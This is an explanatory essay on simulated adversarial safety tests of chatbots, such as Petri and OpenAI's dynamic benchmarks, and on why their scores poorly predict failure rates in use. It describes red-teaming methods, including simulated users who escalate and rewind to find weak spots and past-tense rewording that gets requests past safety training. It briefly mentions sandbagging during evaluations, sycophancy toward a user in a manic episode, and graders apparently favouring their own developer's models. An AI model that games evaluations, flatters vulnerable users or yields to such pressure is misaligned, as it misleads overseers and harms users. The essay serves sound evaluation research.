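# Simulated adversarial safety tests of AI models: how well their scores predict behaviour in deployment

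## What do these tests stand in for, and what would it mean for them to predict?

A simulated adversarial safety test is a staged conversation between two AI models. One, the target model, is the one a developer is thinking of releasing. The other, the simulated user, plays a person who presses the target over many turns for something it should not give, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement to stop taking a medicine. A grader, either a third AI model or a person, then labels the target's responses as acceptable or not, and the developer reports the share that failed.

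A large language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. In an ordinary chatbot, that text opens with a system prompt, standing instructions that the company running the service writes and users normally do not see. The user's messages and the model's responses then alternate, and each message or response is one turn. The model bases each response on the conversation so far, so the length of a test matters. The model may refuse a request in the first message but comply with the same request at the fifteenth turn, after the user has built a story or a professional excuse around it. The output is also partly random, so the same conversation can end in refusal on one run and compliance on the next.

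A developer wants to know how a model will behave with its users, but cannot observe this before release. Waiting until release to find out could let even rare failures reach many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them received one response a week, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses would occur 7,000 times a week. Some releases are also irreversible, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them for download. The developer therefore has to judge the model's safety beforehand, using test conversations in place of real ones. Such a test is a proxy evaluation, meaning that its score stands in for something nobody can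 measure directly before release, here the safety of the model in real use.

### Finding failures, ranking models, estimating rates

Developers want three different things from such tests, and it is easy to run them together.

One purpose of these tests is to find failures. This is the traditional aim of red-teaming, the organised search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A single transcript is enough to show that a model can fail in a particular way. If a simulated user persuades the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it hardly matters that the user sounded a little odd, provided a real person could have typed the same words. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the model can't fail, because the search may just have been poor.

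Tests can also be used to rank models, for example to judge whether model A is safer than model B, or whether this month's version is safer than last month's. A test can be useful for ranking even if its estimates of failure rates are badly wrong. If it overstates every model's failure rate tenfold, the order stays the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error differs between models, for instance because one developer has trained its model on conversations much like those in the test.

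Estimating how often a failure will occur in use demands the most of a test. The test conversations have to resemble real ones, and in the right proportions, because the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of all conversations, most of which are ordinary requests such as those for recipes or help with spreadsheets.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinctions in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's study of its own models. They separate stress-testing a model in rare situations from learning which misbehaviours will appear in deployment and how often, and they check their own forecasts in three ways. Taxonomy coverage is whether their list of failures included every important kind that turned up after release. Directional accuracy is how often they correctly predicted whether a known failure would become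 more or less common. Rate calibration is how close the predicted rate came to the observed one. They call calibration the most ambitious of these, since a forecast that gets the rates right also gets the direction right, but not vice versa.

Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI uses, is useful for finding failures but not for estimating how often they will occur in deployment. It consists of real conversations that OpenAI's staff selected because earlier models had answered them badly. Suppose a new model fails on 30 out of 100 of them (the number is invented). Engineers can start work at once on those 30 failures, all of them responses to words that real users wrote. But the 30% rate can't be used to estimate how often users will meet a failure, because the set leaves out thousands of uneventful conversations.

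### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists and educational testers have two terms for whether a test is a good stand-in, and a driving test helps explain them. *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, compares judging a model's readiness for the clinic by its exam results to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules.

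Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A written driving test is meant to measure the ability to drive, but it measures knowledge of the rules, which is only part of that ability and not the hardest part. Predictive validity is how well a test's scores predict a later, independently measured outcome. A researcher could assess the written test's predictive validity by collecting the scores of several thousand new drivers and comparing them with the drivers' accident records five years later.

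Whether a test measures the right thing is a separate question from how well it predicts behaviour. A written driving test might predict accidents fairly well only because careful people both study for exams and drive slowly. A road test seems to measure the right thing, but it could predict poorly if candidates drive well for 40 minutes with an examiner in the passenger seat and not afterwards.

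For chatbots, problems with construct validity begin when the benchmark is designed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a fixed scoring rule) and describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy". The designer first turns an abstract notion such as safety into a set of scenarios, then turns the model's behaviour in those scenarios into a number. Either step can reduce validity. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Without such a basis, it is unclear what a change in the score means. For example, halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve its users' exposure to harm. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating their counts as indicative.

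Evidence of predictive validity is even scarcer, because it requires data from after release, and for most chatbots the developer holds those data. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) complain in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes the scores are supposed to represent. Their clearest case is an older kind of AI, the Epic sepsis model, which was widely used in hospitals to predict sepsis. It did well in its maker's internal validation but then missed 67% of cases. This comparison is the driving researcher's procedure carried out in practice, and it was possible because a hospital can establish later whether a patient had sepsis. However, Mondal and Bhardwaj collected their 28 cases of disappointing deployment to support a position, and such a collection can't show how often a good score preceded a good result.

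### What there is to predict

Asking whether a test predicts "real-world reliability" assumes that reliability is a single quantity. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as a system consistently performing its intended function under the conditions it was designed for. This definition is sensible but does not specify the unit to count.

It matters a good deal whether failures are counted per response, per conversation or per user. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and that 100,000 users each receive 1,000 responses a year, ten to a conversation. That makes 10,000 failures a year. If they fall at random, about one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure, and nearly one user in ten meets at least one during the year. If they all fall on the same 1,000 users, perhaps people who return to the chatbot night after night in a crisis,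 then 1% of users meet an average of ten failures each and the rest meet none. The rate per response is the same in both cases, but hardly anyone would call them equally safe. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term distributional concealment for the general problem that a good average can hide severe failure in one group. Williams and colleagues had their graders label only the last response in each conversation, so their figures are rates per response and don't show how failures are spread across users.

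Bengio and colleagues use the usual definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Most safety tests record only the probability. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues examined, 166 use a pass-or-fail share as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

Yu and colleagues also give an example of how much this can hide. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the copyright items in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They multiply that rate by rough estimates of four other things: how often users send requests of this kind, how often an infringement leads to legal action, how many queries a medium-sized platform handles in a year, and the typical damages, about $31,600. The result is an expected liability of about $10,000 a year. Using damages from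 the upper end of the range, about $2.9 million, raises that figure roughly ninetyfold with no change in the model's behaviour. They offer the calculation as an illustration, and some of its inputs are little better than guesses, but the result is sensitive to severity whatever the exact inputs.

For some harms, the worst case matters far more than the average. If a model can give a novice usable help with a biological weapon, a rate of one conversation in ten million is little reassurance, because the person in that conversation may have come for exactly that help and will keep trying. The developer needs to know whether a determined person can get the help at all, so the task is again to find failures. A test could therefore predict the rate of everyday failures very well without predicting the worst case, or the reverse.

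### Offline and online measurement

Checking a forecast requires one measurement before release and another after it. Offline measurement uses test conversations, while online measurement uses live traffic, often by giving two groups of users different models and comparing the results. Offline measurement harms nobody and lets a developer give two models exactly the same conversation. Online measurement covers the actual users by definition, but it comes late, and live traffic shifts for reasons unrelated to the model. Williams and colleagues found that in ChatGPT, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. They point out that updates to the system prompt confound even that comparison.

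The online figure can be wrong too, because live traffic also has to be graded. Williams and colleagues ran the same AI graders on the responses they generated before release and on production traffic (conversations between the released model and its real users) afterwards. This usefully makes the two rates comparable, but a grader that misses a kind of harm before release will also miss it afterwards, and the forecast will look accurate regardless. When the two rates agree, the test has predicted the graders' labels. Whether those labels track harm to users is again a question of construct validity, and answering it takes other field data, such as users' reports and investigations of incidents.

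### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for their finding that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict a system's real-world usefulness or risk. Test scores tend to overstate usefulness, because models may have seen the questions in training and laboratory tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard. For example, one coding agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

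The review describes several weaknesses in safety testing. Many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to, for example because a model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. In experiments, some models have also performed below their ability during evaluations, which is known as sandbagging. And no set of tests anticipates every way a model can fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), whom the review cites, showed that just rewriting a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's safety training.

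Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) studied language models fine-tuned (trained further) to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks changed little. The experiment therefore revealed errors that the benchmarks missed. It doesn't seem to support the inference Bengio and colleagues draw, that some harms surface only in deployment, because these errors surfaced in an experiment.

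In a medical example from the same passage, Bengio and colleagues write that models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. The example comes from *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a safety-validation exercise that drew on red-teaming and examined an AI agent for patient education and follow-up calls. In *A New Realm of AI Safety & Validation*, Bhimani (2025), chief medical officer of Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, reports that 6,234 US clinicians evaluated 307,038 calls. This looks much more like a very large test than a record of use by ordinary patients, so it is weak evidence about how far test results differ from behaviour in use.

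The gap is still a reasonable reading of the evidence as a whole, but most of that evidence concerns benchmarks with fixed questions. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 rely on isolated single-turn exchanges. Simulated users who argue, backtrack and try again over many turns are partly an attempt to fix this defect. Results from multiple-choice papers are therefore not a fair basis for judging simulators, but we also can't assume that simulators have fixed the problem. How well does a score from a simulated conversation predict how often, and in what ways, the released model will fail with real people? Is the prediction good enough for finding failures, ranking models or estimating failure rates?

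## How does a simulated adversarial conversation work, and what does its score count?

Petri is an open-source tool for running simulated conversations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in October 2025. Petri uses three AI models: a simulated user (the documentation calls it the auditor), the target model and a grader (the judge).

### One run of Petri

A run begins with a seed instruction, a few sentences of plain English that describe a situation for the simulated user to stage. *Petri Concepts*, a guide by Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool, follows one seed from start to finish. The seed, which contains no dialogue, tells the simulated user to play someone near the start of a manic episode who doesn't realise it, and to see whether the target will support irrational or destructive plans.

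The simulated user first writes a system prompt for the target, which may be as plain as "You are a helpful assistant". It can also declare tools, such as a file reader or an email program. When the target uses one of these tools, the simulated user makes up the result, and no code runs. After this setup, it writes the opening message. In the example, the person has been awake for two days, intends to empty their savings that night and drive to Nevada, and wants help planning the trip.

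The two models then take turns. The simulated user reads the target's latest response and writes the next message or tool result. This continues until the simulated user ends the conversation or reaches a turn limit. The default limit in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* is 30 turns. The target receives the system prompt, the messages and the tool results, but not the seed or the simulated user's reasoning.

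The simulated user can also rewind the conversation. Suppose the target urges the person to talk to someone they trust before doing anything. The simulated user can go back to an earlier point and try a milder opening, perhaps leaving out the savings and asking for ideas for a spontaneous road trip. It can use everything it learned from the abandoned branch, which the target has no record of. A real person could do something similar by opening a new chat. But in a run with several rewinds, the simulated user is searching for a weak spot, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

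When the conversation ends, the grader reads the transcript, including the abandoned branches. It scores the target from 1 to 10 on each of several dozen dimensions and explains each score in writing, citing particular messages. In the manic-episode example, a typical score is 6 for unprompted sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), because the target offered encouragement and practical help once the request became milder.

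Some dimensions score the run itself, such as whether the simulated user set up a coherent scenario or the conversation became repetitive. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to check these scores first, because the target's scores from a botched run are meaningless. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the post that announced the tool, describes early versions of the simulated user that browbeat the target and others that gave up after one refusal. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user, it mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts.

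Leading questions were a subtler fault. In tests of whether a target would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative, the simulated user sometimes asked, for example, whether any authorities ought to know. A target that then contacted the authorities was following a suggestion, so the run no longer measured initiative.

### Petri's releases and its relative scores

For the first release, Anthropic ran 14 models on 111 seeds and scored them on 36 dimensions. Five models from three developers each served as simulated user and as grader, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 gradings for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest profile. Anthropic made both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the testing tool, though using other developers' models as graders offers some protection against bias.

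Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) followed in January. It added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and measures to make the scenarios more realistic. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May that Anthropic had transferred development to Meridian Labs as version 3.0 came out. Anthropic says others will see the results as neutral if the tool is independent of any AI lab. Meridian Labs now works on Petri with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The tool has 38 built-in dimensions.

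Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms. The average on a dimension depends on how many of the seeds give the target an occasion for that behaviour, and Anthropic calls this number largely arbitrary. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 111 seeds give the target an occasion to deceive a user, and it averages 0.5 on those and 0 on the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its deception score is 0.09. Adding 70 seeds on other subjects cuts the score to 0.055, although the model has not changed. Comparisons between models that faced the same seeds and graders are more reliable, and Meridian Labs recommends looking at differences between runs rather than the scores themselves.

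Even repeated runs of one seed differ somewhat, because by default the simulated user invents new files, replies and surrounding software each time. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, an article on using Petri to look for covert misbehaviour, gives this as one reason the runs are hard to compare.

### OpenAI's dynamic benchmarks

OpenAI uses simulated users more narrowly, to test how its models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (safety documentation) for the models OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August, describes these tests as "dynamic" benchmarks. In each, a simulated user holds an extended conversation with the target and presses it in ways OpenAI describes as realistic yet adversarial.

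Older multi-turn tests used a fixed dialogue and graded only the response the target added to it. Their scores therefore didn't reflect whether the target would have calmed the user or made matters worse earlier in the conversation. In the dynamic benchmarks, each new user message depends on the target's responses, so the same starting case can develop differently with each model.

As with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI built the cases around situations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Cases chosen this way may miss weaknesses that first appear in a new model.

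OpenAI grades every response the target writes in these conversations, and the score is the share of responses that don't violate its safety policies. Its standard evaluations grade only the final response.

### How the counting rule makes the score

What a test counts can change its score a great deal. In an invented test of ten conversations, each with 20 responses from the target, the grader finds six bad responses. All six are in three of the conversations, and only one conversation ends with a bad response.

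| What the tester counts | Acceptable | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 194 of 200 | 97% |
| Final responses | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Conversations without a bad response | 7 of 10 | 70% |

All three scores are correct counts of the same transcripts. The first is the natural choice for estimating how much bad text a model produces, but extra harmless responses raise it. Adding 20 to each conversation would bring it to 98.5%. Grading only the last response makes sense when a fixed dialogue leads up to one critical request. In a free-running conversation, it can miss earlier failures, and here it misses two of the three conversations that went wrong. A developer who wants to know how many people would encounter a failure needs the share of conversations.

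The share of acceptable responses usually can't be converted into the share of conversations without a failure unless the transcripts are available, because failures can cluster in a few conversations. If 99% of responses are acceptable and each conversation has 20 responses, about 82% of conversations contain no failure when failures are independent, and as many as 99% when they cluster completely. OpenAI publishes the share of acceptable responses for its dynamic benchmarks, so readers can't tell from it how many simulated users met a failure.

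Testers can also run the same scenario several times and keep the worst result. If a model has a 70% chance of passing a scenario and attempts are independent, it passes five times in a row only 17% of the time, and ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. Worst-case scoring suits harms for which a determined person would keep trying. OpenAI uses it in a test of sophisticated attempts to get round a model's refusals, where the result depends on the attacker's budget.

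According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, Petri averages the scores from repeated runs of a scenario unless the user chooses another rule, such as the maximum. If five runs score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8 for concerning behaviour, the default rule gives 2.4 and the maximum gives 8.

### What the extra turns add

Two studies compare single messages with whole conversations, and both report far more failures in conversations. It is not immediately clear how much of the increase comes from the model's behaviour and how much from the way the studies count failures.

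*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, gave its simulated user 32 personalities, one for each combination of high and low on five traits such as agreeableness and extraversion. The simulated user held 6,300 conversations with seven models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 2. The conversations covered sexual content, misinformation and violence. The score was the share of conversations with at least one harmful response. It rose with the maximum length of the conversation, from 5.7% at five turns to 6.7% at six and 7.9% at seven.

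The share of conversations with at least one harmful response rises with length even if the model is no more likely to fail at the seventh turn than at the first. If each response has the same independent chance *p* of being harmful, that share is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for conversations of *n* turns. With *p* at 1.17%, the formula gives 5.7%, 6.8% and 7.9% for five, six and seven turns, almost exactly what Jindal and colleagues observed. They conclude that safety declines steadily as conversations lengthen, but they also mention the simpler possibility that more turns mean more opportunities for a harmful response. The real risk per turn was probably not constant, because the simulated user started mildly and became more direct. Still, the figures give no reason to think that a model becomes less safe as a conversation goes on.

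Their comparison of individual models is better evidence for multi-turn testing. When they sent only the opening questions, as single messages, Llama 2 13B gave harmful responses to 1.9% and Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, to 2.0%. In full conversations, the rates were 2.6% and 8.2%. Single-message tests alone would have made the two models look about equally safe.

The simulated user's personality also seemed to matter. When all five of the user's personality traits were set to high, harm occurred in 13.3% of conversations, compared with 6.7% overall. That was the highest rate among 32 groups of roughly 200 conversations each, so some of the gap is probably due to chance.

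*PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, or PBSUITE (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025), tested a different kind of failure, in which a chatbot breaks the rules that companies often set for their own chatbots. For example, a school may forbid its assistant to edit students' essays. Varshney and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, used an AI model to write 300 sets of such rules for 30 industries. They put the rules in the system prompt and tested 1,100 prohibitions whose violation a grader could recognise from the conversation alone. Breaking these rules would rarely be dangerous, and a standard content filter judged nearly all the prohibited requests safe.

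They tested each model in three ways. In the first, the user asked for something forbidden. In the second, the user sent a few permitted requests and then a forbidden one on the same subject. In the third, one AI model planned an approach and another carried it out in up to seven turns, adapting to the tested model's responses. The failure rates were as follows.

| Target model | Single message | Ordinary multi-turn | Adversarial multi-turn |
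|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |

The middle column shows that putting a few harmless turns before the forbidden request made almost no difference, except for Llama 3.1 8B. The failures appeared when the simulated user adapted and persisted, so a multi-turn test with a passive user would have found little more than a single-turn test did.

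A change in the counting rule also explains part of the jump to the last column. The single-message figures are shares of responses. In the adversarial setting, the simulated user made five separate attempts on each prohibition, and Varshney and colleagues counted the prohibition as broken if any attempt succeeded. As many as 35 responses could therefore count towards one result. If each response had the same independent chance of breaking the prohibition, a rate of 0.8% per response would produce GPT-4o's 25.1%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the required rate is 1.4%, which is below its rate for single messages. This calculation understates the risk in the later turns, because the early turns of each attempt were harmless by design. Even so, the table does not show that pressure made GPT-4o over a hundred times more likely to fail in any given response.

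The single-message figures also depend on which grades the testers counted as failures. The grader used a five-point scale, and only a 5, an explicit violation, counted. If a 4 had counted too, the highest single-message failure rate would have been 12.4% instead of 3.9%.

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had their simulated user escalate on a timetable, from hesitantly mentioning a morally awkward situation in the first fifth of the conversation to openly challenging the assistant in the fourth fifth. Breakdowns became more likely as the emotional intensity rose. Because intensity rose as the conversation got longer, the finding can't show whether intensity or length was responsible. The researchers say they did not aim to replicate real users in full, and the design is reasonable for comparing how several models respond to the same planned escalation.

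### What graders get wrong

All these scores are counts of labels, and an AI model assigns most of the labels. AI graders don't always score the same transcript the same way. When Anthropic had the same grader score the same Petri transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

Graders also differ in how they score. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10, and rated worrying transcripts too leniently. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other graders did, but its scores for the remaining models were closer to theirs. Anthropic treats this as slight evidence that some graders favour their own developer's models. Graders sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned even when their written instructions ruled that out, apparently because something else in the transcript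 deserved attention. Anthropic therefore added dimensions such as "disappointing behaviour" for recording such things.

A grader may also refuse to read the transcript. Meridian Labs changed Petri so that a refusal leaves the transcript without a score instead of crashing the run. If graders refuse the most harmful transcripts most often, which seems likely, the average of the remaining scores will be too favourable.

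Researchers usually validate a grader by having people label a sample of the same responses. For SAGE, three of Microsoft's safety experts labelled 125 to 130 samples for each type of harm. They considered 81% to 85% of what the grader flagged to be harmful (its precision), so roughly one flag in six was a false alarm. The grader flagged 84% to 89% of what the experts considered harmful (its recall). False alarms and missed cases partly cancelled out, which made the total more accurate than the individual labels. The number of flags was 1.01 to 1.10 times the true number of harmful cases (recall divided by precision).

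Varshney and colleagues had two people label 26 responses that GPT-4o gave under adversarial pressure. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 between the two people but only 0.51 between them and the AI grader. Some responses the grader marked as violations did not break the rule in question, and others contained only generic or fictional information. Twenty-six responses are too few to correct the failure rates in PBSUITE, but these errors would make those rates too high. OpenAI's account of its dynamic benchmarks gives no figures for how well the grader agrees with people.

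A grader that is accurate enough for a test with many bad responses may be useless for traffic where they are rare. For example, a grader might catch 90% of bad responses and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable ones. In a hard test where 20% of responses are bad, it would report a rate of 18.8%, which is close. In traffic where ten responses in 100,000 are bad, it would flag nine of them along with about 1,000 acceptable ones, overstating the rate about a hundredfold.

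The counting rule can also multiply these errors. With the same imaginary grader, a faultless model would seem to fail in 18% of 20-response conversations, because each response is another chance of a false alarm. The problem grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI notes that when the attacker has a high budget, both the model and the grader must be reliable in every scenario, so it expects the scores to vary more.

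Reading some of the transcripts is still the basic check. UK AISI's seven-step procedure for analysing transcripts includes inspecting them, and Anthropic recommends that Petri's users review a representative sample by hand.

### The settings behind a score

At most, a score measures how a model behaved with one simulated user, as labelled by one grader, under one set of safeguards. Tests often use fewer safeguards than the public product has. OpenAI runs its tests for disallowed content without system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that block a response before it reaches the user, because it wants the model's own behaviour to be good enough without them. For sexual content, ChatGPT has an added filter that the test omits. A low score on that test therefore does not mean that users will see the responses the grader saw, and the test cannot show whether the filter works.

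Many current models can reason at length before they respond, and the amount of reasoning is another setting. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest level available in the product because it says most use happens there. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic turned extended reasoning off by default for its own and OpenAI's models, hoping to elicit a wider range of behaviour. Neither company's scores from these tests measure how a model behaves when a user has turned the reasoning up.

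In Petri, the simulated user usually invents the system prompt too. An add-on to version 3.0 can run the test with the product's real system prompt and surrounding software.

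## Why is a failure rate in a test not a failure rate in use?

Even if every response were graded correctly and the test used the same settings and safeguards as the public product, the failure rate in an adversarial test would differ from the rate in use, because the two rates are averages over different conversations.

Imagine sorting everything people do with a chatbot into kinds of conversation, such as recipes, help with spreadsheets, crises at three in the morning and attempts to get weapon instructions. Each kind has a weight *w*, its share of all conversations, and a failure rate *f*, the share of conversations of that kind in which the model fails. The failure rate in use is the sum of the products:

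rate in use = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

The failure rate in a test is the same kind of sum, but the test's author chooses the weights. An adversarial test gives nearly all the weight to hard conversations and none to requests for recipes.

Suppose a model has only two kinds of conversation, hard and easy, and one in 10,000 is hard. The test consists entirely of hard ones. The developer trains a successor to do better on the test, and the training makes the new model slightly worse at the easy ones.

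| | Original model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in hard conversations (the test result) | 10% | 5% |
| Failures per 100,000 other conversations | 1 | 3 |
| Contribution of hard conversations to the rate in use, per 100,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Contribution of other conversations, per 100,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Rate in use, per 100,000 | about 2 | about 3.5 |

The successor fails half as often as the original model in the test, but its users encounter 75% more failures. This is because the test overstates the original model's failure rate 5,000-fold and the successor's only about 1,400-fold.

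Whether the test ranks the models correctly depends on how common hard conversations are in use. If more than about 1 conversation in 2,500 were hard, the successor would be the safer model in use too. Adding even 1,000 ordinary conversations to the test would hardly help, since either model would most likely not fail in any of them.

The problem also affects AI models other than chatbots. In an example from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), an image recogniser gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right, and its maker has promised a customer 90% accuracy overall. Two testers each pick 1,000 images. One picks 900 cats and 100 dogs, and the recogniser passes with 94%. The other picks 100 cats and 900 dogs, and it fails with 86%. Both testers would have got the same score if they had weighted their results by the ratio of cats to dogs in real use.

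### Reweighting by real-world frequency

A developer can make the same correction for conversations by measuring each *f* in the test and then applying the weights from real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a version of this called importance sampling, in which the tester runs failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then scales their results back down.

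Suppose the tester of the original model runs 1,000 conversations, half of them hard. Hard conversations are then 5,000 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure in a hard conversation counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Ordinary conversations are half as common in the test as in use, so each failure in one counts as two. The model fails in about 50 of the 500 hard conversations. After weighting, that comes to 0.01 of a failure per 1,000 conversations, or 1 per 100,000, which is the correct figure for what hard conversations contribute to the failure rate in use. Finding 50 such failures in live traffic would have taken about five million conversations.

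The estimate for the ordinary half is less reliable. About 199 out of 200 tests of this size would find no failures in the ordinary conversations and give a total rate of 1 per 100,000. The remaining test would find one failure and give a total rate of about 200 per 100,000. The average estimate over many such tests is the correct 2 per 100,000, but no single test gives an estimate close to that.

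Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) state the formal condition in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, which develops a rule for when a developer can stop testing. The ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in the test must be known and must have an upper limit. A test made only of hard conversations breaks this condition, because ordinary conversations occur in use but never in the test. Li and colleagues meet the condition by drawing a fixed share of test inputs at the frequencies with which they occur in use. If that share is one in ten, the ratio cannot exceed ten for any input.

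Yu and colleagues reweighted the published refusal rates of 20 models on AIR 2024, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. For each category of request, they multiplied the share that a model did not refuse by that category's share of queries in WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. The results for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, were as follows.

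| Category | Refused in the test | Share of WildChat queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

(The main text of the paper swaps the last two categories. The figures here follow its appendix, which agrees with the arithmetic.)

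The test failure rates differ by a factor of nine between the best and worst categories, and the estimated frequencies by a factor of about 1,000. Yu and colleagues write that the reweighting preserves the ranking of models. It does within a category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but it may not when the categories are added together. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests and Llama 3 8B refused 83%. The weighted estimates add up to about 2,000 failures per 100,000 queries for Claude 3 Opus and 1,370 for Llama 3 8B. Llama's total is lower because it refused more of the sexual requests, which dominate the total.

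Yu and colleagues do not offer the figures as precise estimates. They warn that WildChat is a biased sample of use, and that frequency leaves out severity, so twice the failure rate on extremism could do far more than twice the harm. I would not rely on the absolute numbers at all, because the formula assumes that the sexual queries in WildChat are as hard for the model as the sexual requests in the benchmark. The benchmark requests were written to be refused, while many of the real ones may be mild. The formula also omits harmful responses to innocent questions, which in the invented example made up half the original model's failures and most of the successor's.

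### Where reweighting fails

If a test leaves out a kind of conversation, reweighting the results can't correct for the omission, because there is no measured failure rate to weight. The test's author may not have thought of that kind of conversation, or it may not exist yet. Li and colleagues point out that the tasks people bring to a system change over time, and that beta testers may not use it the way the general public will.

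The weights are often unknown. Zhao notes that a public dataset is only a stand-in for the use a developer cares about. A company's own records also have gaps, because some important groups of users appear rarely, privacy rules limit what analysts can look at, and only some users send feedback. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is hard, a log of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no hard ones.

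An error in the weights given to different kinds of input matters more when the model's performance varies more between them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares two models on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o answered about 91% of one set correctly and 55% of the other. Its average is about 87% with nine-tenths of the weight on the easier set, and about 59% with nine-tenths on the harder set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well on both, so changing the mix made little difference. In safety testing, the failure rates in hard and ordinary conversations can differ by a factor of thousands.

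An estimate of the failure rate in use should reflect uncertainty about the weights. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the weights from a log of past use and keeps a range of possible weights, since a short log rarely justifies a single set. In the invented example, suppose we know only that between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 3,000 conversations are hard. The original model's rate in use is then between 1.3 and 4.3 per 100,000, which is an imprecise forecast. However, the successor does worse than the original across the whole range of possible weights, so we can still rank the two models without knowing their exact rates.

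Reweighting also requires the inputs within each kind to be similarly difficult. The partition in *More Agents, More Reliable?* is meant to group inputs this way, but a topic label such as "self-harm" does not. If the test contains only the harder inputs on a topic, weighting the topic correctly will still give the wrong failure rate. Even the format of a prompt can affect its difficulty. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format without changing the meaning moved Llama 2 13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

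The last difficulty is that the weights can depend on the model. The formula treats users as fixed, but in a long conversation the user's next message is partly a reaction to what the model just wrote. A warm, talkative model may keep a distressed person chatting for hours, while a curt one may end the conversation after a few turns. People also learn what a model is willing to do and bring it more requests of that kind. Data about the old model's users therefore can't show how common hard conversations will be with its successor. If the successor's manner tripled their share to 3 in 10,000, its failure rate in use would be about 4.5 per 100,000, not 3.5.

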